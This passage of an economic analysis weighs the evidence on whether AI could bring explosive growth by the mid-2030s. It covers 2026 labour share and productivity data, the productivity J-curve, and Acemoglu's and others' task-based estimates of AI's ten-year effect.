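With an elasticity of substitution (e) of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2 percent, because software is about 2 percent of GDP. Unlimited free cognitive work, estimated at a third of GDP, would raise output by 50 percent. Spread over ten years, that is about 4 extra percentage points of growth a year, which would be historic but far from explosive. Jones's example of slow adoption is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known robot car race in 2005. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026)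 suggests that the inventions of the past 150 years, including electricity and computers, may have been needed just to keep American growth at 2 percent.

The need for physical capital is another reason to expect advance notice. Jones and Tonetti assume a capital stock worth three years of output, of which 5 percent wears out each year. For that stock to grow by 30 percent a year, investment would have to equal 35 percent of it, or 105 percent of output, which is impossible. Even if investment doubled from 20 to 40 percent of output, it could sustain that growth only if the stock were worth no more than about 1.1 years of output. Explosive growth therefore requires each dollar of capital to produce more than twice as much as it does now. Some of that increase would come from building robots, factories and power stations, and construction on that scale would appear in investment figures before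 it raised output much.

Bottlenecks do not guarantee a long warning, though. In the formula above, removing a third of costs multiplies output by 1.5, removing two thirds by 3, and removing 95 percent by 20. The lower e is, the later the large gains come. Jones writes that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. The acceleration would be gradual if the last weak links were removed one by one over half a century. But if one general technology removed many of them within a few years, bottlenecks would keep output figures ordinary until shortly before the acceleration.

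The Bayesian Investor blogger expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He argues that Jones and Tonetti's data, whose series end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show the effect of general-purpose AI. Most of his argument depends on his timetable for robots, which is a personal forecast extrapolated from progress on cognitive tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks.

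Growth data would give the shortest warning if AI sped up AI research before it did much else, because the national accounts record little of what laboratories do with their own systems. The GATE model cannot represent this case properly. Potlogea and Ho note that in GATE, software can improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates at the same time, whereas people who expect such a surge think it could happen inside a few data centres.

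### Nordhaus's other indicators in 2026

Labour's share of output in American non-farm business fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data reported by The Tribune (2026). Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because the bureau revises its figures. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the bureau's first estimate for the second quarter as 52.9 percent. The next estimate was 52.8 percent, published in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The bureau must since have raised that figure by at least 0.2 points for 53.0 percent to be a new low in November.

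A broader measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, also fell, to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half.

Nordhaus would count this as a positive result, but it does not bring his date forward. The labor share in the non-farm business sector was just over 64 percent in 2001, according to economist Ray Perryman's *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (Texas Border Business, 2026), so it has since fallen by about 0.45 percentage points a year. At that pace, the capital share would rise from 47 to 80 percent by about 2100, the date Nordhaus calculated from data ending in 2015.

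The fall also has many other explanations. Much of it followed the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, before AI could have had any effect. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) lists weaker unions, globalisation, corporate concentration and tax policy, and quotes the economist Elise Gould, who blames workers' lack of bargaining power. Perryman adds that depreciation takes nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income, and that investment in computers and software raises depreciation because these assets wear out quickly. He describes the fall since the start of 2025 as steep. An AI investment boom could cause some of that fall through depreciation and chip makers' profits, even if AI replaced no workers.

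The closest recent evidence on the information share of capital covers new spending rather than the total stock. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share of 0.7 percent. Even if that rate of spending continued indefinitely, and the equipment lost a quarter of its value each year, the stock would settle at about 5.6 percent of GDP. That is less than 2 percent of all capital if total capital is worth three years of output. The information share could therefore stay far below Nordhaus's 80 percent level during any plausible boom. The doubling in investment could reflect real demand, expensive chips, or investors' mistaken optimism.

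Nordhaus's remaining indicator, real capital relative to output, is hard to interpret. At 30 percent growth, the value of capital must fall relative to output, so a flat or falling ratio at current prices is not evidence against an acceleration. A rise would not be good evidence for one either, because the ratio also rises in any recession, when output falls but the buildings remain. The extra AI spending, 0.7 percent of GDP, adds less than a quarter of a percent to the total capital stock each year, because the stock equals three years of output.

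### How often the tests would miss an acceleration in 2035

Data from 2026 rule out some paths to explosive growth in 2035. One is a smooth curve with k equal to 1. Another is a sector growing by 50 percent a year, which would already be adding about 2 percentage points to growth. A third is a world in which investors behave like GATE's planner.

However, the paths that give the longest warning are mostly too slow to reach explosive growth by 2035. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulations, the acceleration takes most of a century. A sceptic who finds their model convincing has good reason to start with a low probability of explosive growth by 2035, but cannot then use the model's long warning to count ordinary growth in 2026 as further evidence. The likelihood ratio depends on how likely ordinary growth in 2026 would be if explosive growth did arrive by 2035. In that case, something must have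 removed the bottlenecks quickly, and quick paths leave early data unchanged.

If explosive growth is due in 2035, between 70 and 90 percent of the paths leading to it would probably look ordinary on these indicators in 2026. This estimate is a judgement based on the lead times above, and someone who thinks that physical construction must begin a decade ahead would choose a lower figure. Even if the indicators never gave a false alarm in a world without an acceleration, ordinary readings would favour that world by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 to 1.4. That would lower a starting probability of 20 percent to between 15 and 18 percent, and one of 30 percent to between 23 and 28 percent. These reductions are slightly too large, because the labour share has fallen, which is one of the signs that Nordhaus said to look for.

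The tests would miss even more cases under the capability definition, because it allows growth to respond after the deadline. If 95 percent of the paths to a capable system by 2035 would show ordinary growth in 2026, then observing ordinary growth that year lowers a 20 percent probability of such a system only to about 19 percent.

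## Productivity statistics and their delay behind technology

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Hours cannot grow by more than a few percent a year, so almost all of any explosive growth would have to come from output per hour. Sceptics argue that if AI were about to do most of the economy's work, firms that use it should already get more from each hour, and national productivity should be accelerating. They see no such acceleration. Messer (2026) makes the same observation in a Fortune commentary, *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, but does not conclude that AI is weak. He expects the boom to appear once companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building with it.

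### The latest figures

The premise that productivity growth has not picked up is, taken literally, out of date. Productivity in the American nonfarm business sector grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as output grew by 3.7 percent and hours by 0.1 percent, according to preliminary Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported by The Tribune. Over the full year productivity rose by 2.1 percent. It has risen by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019.

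A single quarter means little. Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* reports that economists had expected growth of 2.8 percent and adds that the series is volatile from quarter to quarter. Growth in the third quarter a year earlier was even higher, at 4.9 percent according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*, but by early 2026 it had almost stopped.

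The 3.6 percent estimate of third-quarter productivity growth will probably be revised up. On 25 November the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026). If growth in business output is also revised up by 0.9 points and hours are unrevised, productivity growth will be about 4.5 percent for the quarter and 2.3 percent for the year.

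Revisions to hours worked also change productivity figures. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025, without changing its output figures. Together with growth in the following quarter, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* describes a possible error in the lower figures. Many firms include unauthorised immigrants in the headcount they report to the bureau, but leave them out of their unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. The bureau later uses the insurance reports to correct its headcount. If many such workers are missing from those reports, true hours are higher and true productivity is lower than the published figures.

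*America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) summarises the San Francisco Fed's calculations, which compare recent productivity growth with that of the 1990s computer boom. The calculations cover the whole business sector, so they differ slightly from the bureau's headline series.

| US output per hour | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Business sector, 1996–2004 | 3.3 percent |
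| Business sector, 2005–2022 | 1.5 percent |
| Business sector, early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 percent |
| Nonfarm business, 2007–2019 | 1.5 percent |
| Nonfarm business, late 2019 to third quarter 2026 | 2.2 percent |
| Nonfarm business, year to third quarter 2026 | 2.1 percent |

So productivity growth has risen by 0.7 to 1 percentage point, depending on the series, but is still slower than in the 1990s boom. A sceptic can restate the premise to fit these numbers by saying that AI systems and their use advanced a great deal between 2023 and 2026, yet productivity growth over the latest year was no higher than the average since 2019. The economy as a whole hasn't grown unusually fast either, because firms added few hours of work while output per hour rose. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026) puts GDP growth over the four quarters to mid-2026 at 2.1 percent,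 in line with the San Francisco Fed's estimate of the trend.

Total factor productivity looks weaker. The quarterly rates in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* average about 1.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026. The bank also publishes a version that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, since a factory that runs an extra shift has not improved its technology. That version averages about −0.4 percent over the same period, and was about −2.2 percent in each of the last two quarters. It is implausible that American firms' technology got worse at that rate, so the quarterly figures must be quite noisy. They probably also predate the bureau's upward revision of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Even so, they show little sign of a technology boom.

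There is less evidence from outside the United States. In Canada, purchases of computers and related equipment rose 28 percent in the first half of 2026, but about 75 percent of this equipment is imported, so its production adds to other countries' GDP. Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP* cites economists at the Royal Bank of Canada who judge the net effect on Canadian GDP to be neutral. Davidson's threshold is defined in terms of world output. If AI raises productivity first in the country that builds it, American figures will show the gain earlier than world figures but overstate its global size.

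### How much of the rise is due to AI

The timing of the recent pickup in US productivity growth counts against AI as its original cause. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago, in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), dates the faster trend from mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and when AI investment was small relative to the economy. Americans were also starting more businesses and changing jobs more often at the time, which can raise productivity by itself. Syverson does not rule out that AI has since taken over as a cause. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve Board staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, similarly judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far and that the pickup mostly reflects factors that came before generative AI.

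Growth accounting splits the rise into parts without measuring AI's effect directly. In the San Francisco Fed's figures, investment and heavier use of existing resources contributed 1.3 points of the 2.5 percent annual growth since 2023, nearly double their contribution in the previous 18 years. Annual growth from everything else, including better technology and more skilled workers, rose by roughly 0.4 points. AI could account for more of the rise than this 0.4 points suggests, because investment includes data centres.

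Sytsma's RAND paper *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025) does the same exercise for 2010–2019 and the years since 2023. The largest change is in capital deepening, meaning more capital for each hour worked. Its contribution rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, while total factor productivity improved only modestly. The AI building boom may not explain all of the 0.6-point rise in capital deepening's contribution, because capital per hour also rises faster when hours grow more slowly. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 points a year relative to 2013–2019, and that growth in capital input slowed too. With a capital share of 35 percent, the slower growth in labour alone would add about 0.45 points to the contribution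 of capital deepening.

CSIS favours labour hoarding as the explanation. Firms kept workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and later let their workforce shrink relative to output. That produces a one-time rise in output per hour. In the boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output accelerated to about 5 percent a year. Labour-saving AI would also let firms produce the same output in fewer hours, so national totals cannot distinguish between the two explanations. CSIS therefore compares industries. Those that had kept the most workers through 2021 slowed the growth of their hours most afterwards. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted which industries cut hours or sped up their productivity.

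That is serious evidence against a large AI effect by 2024, when the detailed industry data end, but it provides little information about the systems firms started using in 2025 and 2026.

Studies that use AI adoption instead of exposure are slightly more favourable to AI. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, match industry productivity with a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they use AI. Industries with higher adoption had faster productivity growth, but adoption explains little of the national pickup, most of which comes from a small set of industries. Syverson compares each sector's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–2025 with its contribution in 2007–2019. The increase is larger where more firms use AI, though the relationship could be due to chance. Retail is an exception, because its productivity accelerated with little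 AI use. The correlation more than doubles without retail, but Syverson acknowledges that dropping a sector that doesn't fit the pattern makes the result tenuous.

Productivity in the information industries has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). This is what an AI optimist would expect, and these industries, along with finance and professional services, also use AI the most. But productivity in computing grew quickly long before generative AI, as Nordhaus's tests also showed, so fast growth there is weak evidence that other sectors will follow.

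*Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026) summarises a working paper by Tania Babina and co-authors, in which firms that increased their AI investment had about one percentage point more productivity growth per year between 2018 and 2024. AI investment may not have caused this difference, since well-run firms may invest more in AI. Even if it caused the whole difference, the effect on national productivity growth would be smaller. If such firms produce a fifth of output, they would add 0.2 points per year.

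The economics blogger aleximas was more confident, writing in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that a big upward revision to the aggregate data was showing signs of AI gains. If this was the bureau's early 2026 revision, it came from lower hours, not higher output, and the immigration problem above could explain part of it.

Based on these studies, AI might plausibly explain a few tenths of a percentage point of current productivity growth, though the data are also consistent with no effect. Limited use is one reason to expect a small effect. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Adoption is lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Even the adoption rate overstates use, because the Census survey counts a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one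 that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

### From faster tasks to measured output

The small national effect is surprising given experiments in which AI made individual workers much faster. In studies collected by Sytsma, customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour, and the least experienced agents resolved 34 percent more. Management consultants completed 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster. Programmers finished certain tasks in as little as half the time. All these studies used systems far weaker than those of 2026.

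When AI speeds up one task, output of the finished product rises by less. Suppose that writing code takes up 30 percent of the time between an idea and a software release, and design, review and testing take up the rest. If AI doubles the speed of writing code, the team saves 15 percent of its time and can release about 18 percent more software. If reviewers cannot keep up with the extra code, the increase is smaller.

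The national accounts can also leave out part of the gain that reaches the product. If the team's customers pay the same subscription for software that now improves more often, the firm's revenue does not change, and measured output rises only if statisticians recognise the better quality and lower their price index. Free chatbots are an extreme case, since GDP largely omits what their users gain from them.

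Some of the gains may also never have existed. Fortune (2026) reports on Federal Reserve research in which executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than the researchers could find in indicators such as revenue. The researchers attributed the gap to "delayed output realizations". But in a 2025 experiment that Sytsma cites, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down on complex, realistic work while the programmers believed they were working faster. Today's tools are much better and may well have reversed the slowdown, but the experiment still shows that people can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. Executives' impressions are therefore poor evidence that a delayed boom is coming.

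### Electric motors, computers and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Businesses had invested heavily in computers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, while national productivity growth stayed low. Productivity growth surged in the late 1990s, and most economists now attribute the surge to information technology. Only some economists recognised the change while it was under way.

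Electricity took longer to raise productivity, according to the economic historian Paul David's 1990 account, which Sytsma summarises. Factories could first buy electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from a central engine, and early adopters gained little because they only replaced that engine with an electric one. The large gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had redesigned their buildings around many separate motors and could place each machine where the work required it. At least half of American factories still had no electric power in 1919, as Syverson pointed out in Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018).

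Slow adoption explains only part of the delay. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson added a measurement problem, which they call the productivity J-curve. To use a new general technology well, a firm has to train its staff, redesign its processes and reorganise its departments. This work is an investment, since it costs money now and pays off later, but accountants book most of it as a running expense. Sytsma compares two firms that each spend $100 million. One builds a factory, and the national accounts add $100 million to investment. The other develops an AI model, redesigns its processes and retrains its workers, and much of its spending counts as an operating cost.

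A simple example shows how reorganisation distorts productivity statistics. An economy works a fixed number of hours and produces 100 units a year. In years 1 to 3, firms move 2 percent of hours from ordinary production to reorganisation. Each year of reorganisation permanently adds 0.4 units to annual output, starting the following year. In year 4, the reorganisation is complete and all hours return to ordinary production.

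| Year | Output that statisticians count | Uncounted investment | Full output | Measured productivity growth | True productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 98.0 | 2 | 100.0 | −2.0 percent | 0 |
| 2 | 98.4 | 2 | 100.4 | 0.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 3 | 98.8 | 2 | 100.8 | 0.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 4 | 101.2 | 0 | 101.2 | 2.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
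| 5 | 101.2 | 0 | 101.2 | 0 | 0 |

Measured productivity first drops and then jumps, although true productivity rises gently and stops. In years 2 and 3 the measured growth rate is correct, because uncounted investment distorts growth only while its share of output is changing:

measured growth ≈ true growth − yearly rise in the uncounted share of output

Later, statisticians make a second error in measuring total factor productivity, this time overstating technical progress. The reorganised firm has capital that appears on no balance sheet, so they attribute the extra output from that capital to technical progress. For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that the initial period of understatement could last well over a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10 percent.

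### How much a delay can excuse

The formula also implies a limit on how much growth could be hidden today. Hiding one percentage point of productivity growth a year for three years would require uncounted investment to rise by 3 percent of output. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, that is $900 billion a year, roughly twice what Epoch AI counts as measured investment in AI data centres and hardware. An error that large is conceivable if firms are retraining and reorganising on a large scale. For true growth of 10 percent to look like 2 percent for three years, uncounted investment would have to rise by 24 percent of output, and about a quarter of everything Americans produce would be missing from the statistics. The J-curve could therefore hide a moderate boom but not the start of explosive growth.

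The productivity J-curve can explain why a technology with large future effects has small effects now. Syverson writes that even persistently slow productivity growth, despite broad adoption, would not show that AI has no effect. That may be true, but it makes the J-curve useless as support for transformative AI. Falling productivity would fit the dip, flat productivity the stretch after it, and rising productivity the recovery. A technology that never paid off would also produce the dip. If low growth is equally likely with and without a coming transformation, it is not evidence for or against one.

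Forecasters who explain away the productivity figures of 2026 by comparing AI to electricity should, by the same reasoning, expect no explosive growth by 2036. Electricity took 30 to 40 years to go from the first factory motors to faster national growth, and computers took about 20. A 20-year delay from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would end in 2042. Baily, Byrne and colleagues think generative AI has the features of a general-purpose technology and can also speed up invention, but they point out that economies have historically been slow to integrate revolutionary technologies.

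That forecaster could reply that AI may shorten its own delay. A sufficiently capable AI system might plan the reorganisation, write the software and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. Productivity could then grow at an ordinary rate while AI is only a good assistant, and quickly once it can also do the complementary work. This position is coherent, but it relies on a forecast about future systems that past technologies don't support. Alternatively, the forecaster could define transformative AI by capability, in which case a long delay makes today's productivity figures nearly irrelevant.

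The 1990s give some reason to wait for productivity gains to appear in the statistics, though over a shorter period. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between phases of low and high productivity growth. Labour productivity has recently looked stronger than total factor productivity, and the same gap appeared early in the 1990s boom, before the gains became clear. The two measures do not yet give strong evidence of a new high-growth phase, and the bank's economists are only cautiously optimistic. The phase they have in mind is a repeat of the 1990s. A return to growth of 3.3 percent would be very good for living standards, but it would still be about a tenth of the rate that defines explosive growth.

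Productivity figures add little to the growth evidence already considered, because output growth is productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. Most of the new information is in the industry comparisons, which could reveal an effect of AI before it is large enough to change the national total.

### Readings for 2028 and 2030

The argument that AI's gains have not yet reached the productivity statistics becomes testable once its proponents say when the gains should appear. Three-year averages suit this test better than quarterly or annual figures, which fluctuate widely. A natural threshold is 3.3 percent a year, the pace of the 1996–2004 boom, because an ordinary useful technology could easily produce growth below that.

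The table gives rough judgements of how likely several quiet readings would be. These judgements draw on the earlier arithmetic for a sector that brings explosive growth in 2035. If the sector grows by 60 percent a year, it would add more than 2 percentage points to national growth in 2028. If it doubles every year, it would stand out in the national average only after 2030, though it could show up sooner in industry data. The starting probability of 20 percent stands for whatever the forecaster would believe at the time without the reading.

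| Reading | Chance of it if explosive growth comes by 2036 | Chance of it otherwise | A 20 percent probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth averages below 3.3 percent in 2026–2028 | 80 percent | 95 percent | 17 percent |
| It averages below 3.3 percent in 2028–2030 | 50 percent | 90 percent | 12 percent |
| The same in 2028–2030, and the industries that use AI most grow no faster than others | 35 percent | 85 percent | 9 percent |

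If productivity growth does not accelerate through 2028, that should therefore change the forecast little. If it still has not accelerated through 2030, that would be substantial evidence against explosive growth by 2036, particularly if most firms were by then using AI heavily and the industries that adopted it first had not become more productive as a result. At present, productivity is growing faster in the information industries than elsewhere, so they do not meet that last condition.

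Capable AI systems may arrive by 2036 but affect the economy only later. If they do arrive by then, the weakest of these productivity readings might still have a 70 percent chance of occurring. Observing it would lower a 20 percent probability of such systems arriving by 2036 only to about 17 percent.

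## Estimates of AI's ten-year effect built from tasks

Several economists have forecast AI's economic effect over the next ten years by estimating which tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each, then adding up the savings. The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Goldman Sachs had predicted an extra 1.5 percentage points of American productivity growth every year.

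### Hulten's theorem

When an activity becomes cheaper, the whole economy gains roughly in proportion to that activity's share of output. This is Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. For AI it gives

gain in total factor productivity = share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

If AI cuts costs by 10 percent in tasks that make up 5 percent of output, total factor productivity rises by 0.5 percent. The gain is the same whether the saving comes from replacing workers or from helping them work faster. Prices change and workers move to other tasks, but in a competitive economy these shifts barely affect total output as long as the improvement is small, because workers and machines were already where they were worth most.

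### Acemoglu's inputs

To estimate the share of affected tasks, Acemoglu started from a study by Eloundou and co-authors, who had GPT-4 rate 19,265 work tasks by how much of each task AI could do. He counted only tasks in which AI could do more than half of the activities. Weighted by wages, these tasks make up 20 percent of the American economy.

Not all exposed tasks are worth automating. Svanberg and co-authors found that computer vision would pay for itself in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu had no such estimate for other kinds of AI, so he applied the 23 percent to all exposed tasks, which he admits is "not an innocuous step". Since exposed tasks make up 20 percent of the total, the share of affected tasks is 0.23 × 0.20, or 4.6 percent.

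The cost saving comes from two experiments. ChatGPT helped professionals finish short writing tasks 40 percent faster, and an AI assistant made customer service agents 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent. This is a saving on labour, which accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so total costs fall by 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent. The result is

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

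An earlier draft used a labour share of 57 percent and arrived at 0.71 percent, which is the source of the often-quoted 0.7.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He classified 73 percent of the exposed tasks as easy and assumed a labour saving of only 7 percent in the hard ones, half of what the customer service study found. That lowers the total to 0.53 percent. No experiment supports the 7 percent figure, and Acemoglu calls his assumptions here speculative.

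GDP should rise by more than productivity, since firms also invest more. If capital grows in line with output, GDP gains 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade. If investment rises more strongly, the gain is 1.4 to 1.56 percent, which is why many news reports give a figure of 1.5 percent.

### The same formula with other inputs

The formula multiplies its inputs, so several moderate changes together make a very large one. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. They put the share of exposed tasks at 60 percent, based on a study that rates the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. They averaged three experiments to get a labour saving of 40 percent, including one in which programmers finished a task 56 percent faster. Acemoglu leaves that experiment out of his main estimate because it tested a single, very well-defined task.

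Aghion and Bunel's main criticism is that Svanberg's 23 percent figure holds at current costs, whereas Acemoglu treats it as the share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years. If the cost of computing keeps falling by 22 percent a year, about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating after a decade. Acemoglu replies that the total cost of automation would fall more slowly than the cost of computing, since firms also have to pay for programming and data.

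The table replaces Acemoglu's inputs one at a time, and then all together.

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Alternative | Ten-year gain with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of tasks | 20 percent | 60 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Part that is profitable to automate | 23 percent | 50 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Labour saving | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Labour share of costs | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 0.7 percent |
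| All four | – | – | 6.8 percent |

The last row is Aghion and Bunel's central estimate, equal to 0.68 percentage points a year. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points. They also used a simpler method that assumes AI will raise productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s or computers did in the United States around 2000, and got 0.8 to 1.3 points.

Acemoglu has since defended the disputed input on different grounds. In a 2026 essay, he again multiplies 20 percent of work by about a quarter. According to Inc. Russia, the quarter is now his estimate of the share of this work that firms will have automated after ten years, based on how electricity and computers spread. Falling computing costs undermine this version less directly, because it relies on past delays in adoption, which more capable AI might or might not shorten.

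Two newer calculations use larger savings. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for consulting, data analysis and management tasks by 8 percent. Extrapolating this trend gives an average productivity boost of 175 percent. Multiplying that by the 19.9 percent of tasks exposed to AI and a 57 percent labour share gives a gain of about 20 percent over ten years. This is too high because the formula requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Workers who produce 2.75 times as much per hour cost 64 percent less per unit, which lowers the gain to about 7 percent. The calculation also omits whether automating the tasks would be profitable. Including Acemoglu's estimate that 23 percent of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate lowers the gain to 1.7 percent.

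The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. Its *Estimating productivity gains* reports an average time saving of 80 percent. If every American firm adopted such systems over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and total factor productivity by 1.1. The time savings do not count the time spent checking and correcting Claude's answers. When Anthropic later accounted for how often Claude fails at tasks, its productivity estimate fell by about half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in high estimates, but it says the calculation is not a prediction.

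The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates a gain closer to Acemoglu's, at 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055. These figures come from a table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). The table is not fully reliable, since its figures for Aghion and Bunel do not match their paper.

### Large changes

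All these estimates are far below explosive growth, which the formula could hardly produce even with extreme assumptions. Labour makes up about 58 percent of costs, so if AI could profitably do every task in the economy and labour costs fell to zero, total factor productivity would rise by about 58 percent. Acemoglu's adjustment for investment would turn this into a doubling of GDP over ten years, or about 7 percent a year. Explosive growth would multiply GDP by 14 in the same time. The formula also leaves out the feedback from output to new machines.

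Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. This hardly affects Acemoglu's result. With his value of 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, an exact calculation gives 0.69 percent instead of 0.66. For large changes, the answer depends on which version of the formula is used. Suppose tasks that make up 20 percent of costs become ten times cheaper. With the same elasticity, the exact gain is 34 percent. Multiplying the tasks' share by the 90 percent saving gives 18 percent, while Anthropic's method, which multiplies the share by the logarithm of the improvement, would give 58 percent.

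The formula can overstate or understate the gain. The logarithmic version overstates it because the tasks AI makes cheaper shrink as a share of costs and the remaining tasks become the bottleneck.

### Further automation, new tasks and research

Acemoglu's framework allows for larger effects that he leaves out of his estimate. One is the deepening of automation, his term for machines getting better at tasks they already do. He expects little deepening because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software automated. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that he dismisses deepening and new tasks without good arguments, and that deepening can have huge effects on growth.

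Jones and Tonetti give a reason to take the objection seriously. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. An estimate that counts only the saving at the time of adoption misses this later gain. But within Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks, even cutting labour costs to zero would raise total factor productivity by only 2.5 percent. For a larger gain, the improvement would have to spread to other tasks.

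New tasks and products have no such limit. Tyler Cowen, an economist quoted in Language Log's *Macroeconomics of AI*, argues that many of AI's benefits will come from goods that did not exist before, and that these can be worth far more than small savings on old ones. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could matter more than anything in his calculation. He excludes them partly because they are hard to measure and because he thinks the industry is more interested in automation and in making money from personal data. He adds that some new products would be harmful. In his rough calculation based on social media, such products raise GDP by 2 percent but leave people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption.

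The most important omission for the question of transformative AI is research. Acemoglu leaves it out because he considers large scientific advances from AI unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out, but they consider their estimate a lower bound because AI that helps to produce ideas could raise the growth rate permanently. They also see practical limits. An AI system can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which a growth singularity is possible despite such bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

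### A forecast for a given AI

Acemoglu estimates how much productivity would rise if AI stayed roughly as capable as it was in 2023 and developers built the software they were likely to build on those systems. He does not estimate the probability that AI will become much more capable. He writes that revolutionary effects, even something close to a singularity, cannot be completely ruled out, and that his paper does not address them. He cites Nordhaus for the lack of evidence so far, so anyone who counts Nordhaus's tests and Acemoglu's paper as two separate arguments against a singularity is counting some of the same evidence twice.

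A forecaster can accept the 0.66 percent and still think transformative AI likely. The expected gain over ten years is

P(transformative AI) × gain with it + P(no transformative AI) × gain without it

Acemoglu's figure belongs in the last term. It is equally compatible with a probability of 2 percent and one of 40.

The estimate is also weak evidence about that probability. Its inputs are experiments with early AI assistants, GPT-4's ratings of tasks and a study of the cost of computer vision. These would have been much the same in 2023 whether transformative AI was twelve years away or fifty. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and a starting probability of 20 percent stays near 20 percent. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* extrapolates progress in AI but keeps the exposed share of tasks at 19.9 percent, so in its calculation models get faster at the same tasks without learning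 new ones.

### Why Acemoglu doubts that much more capable AI is near

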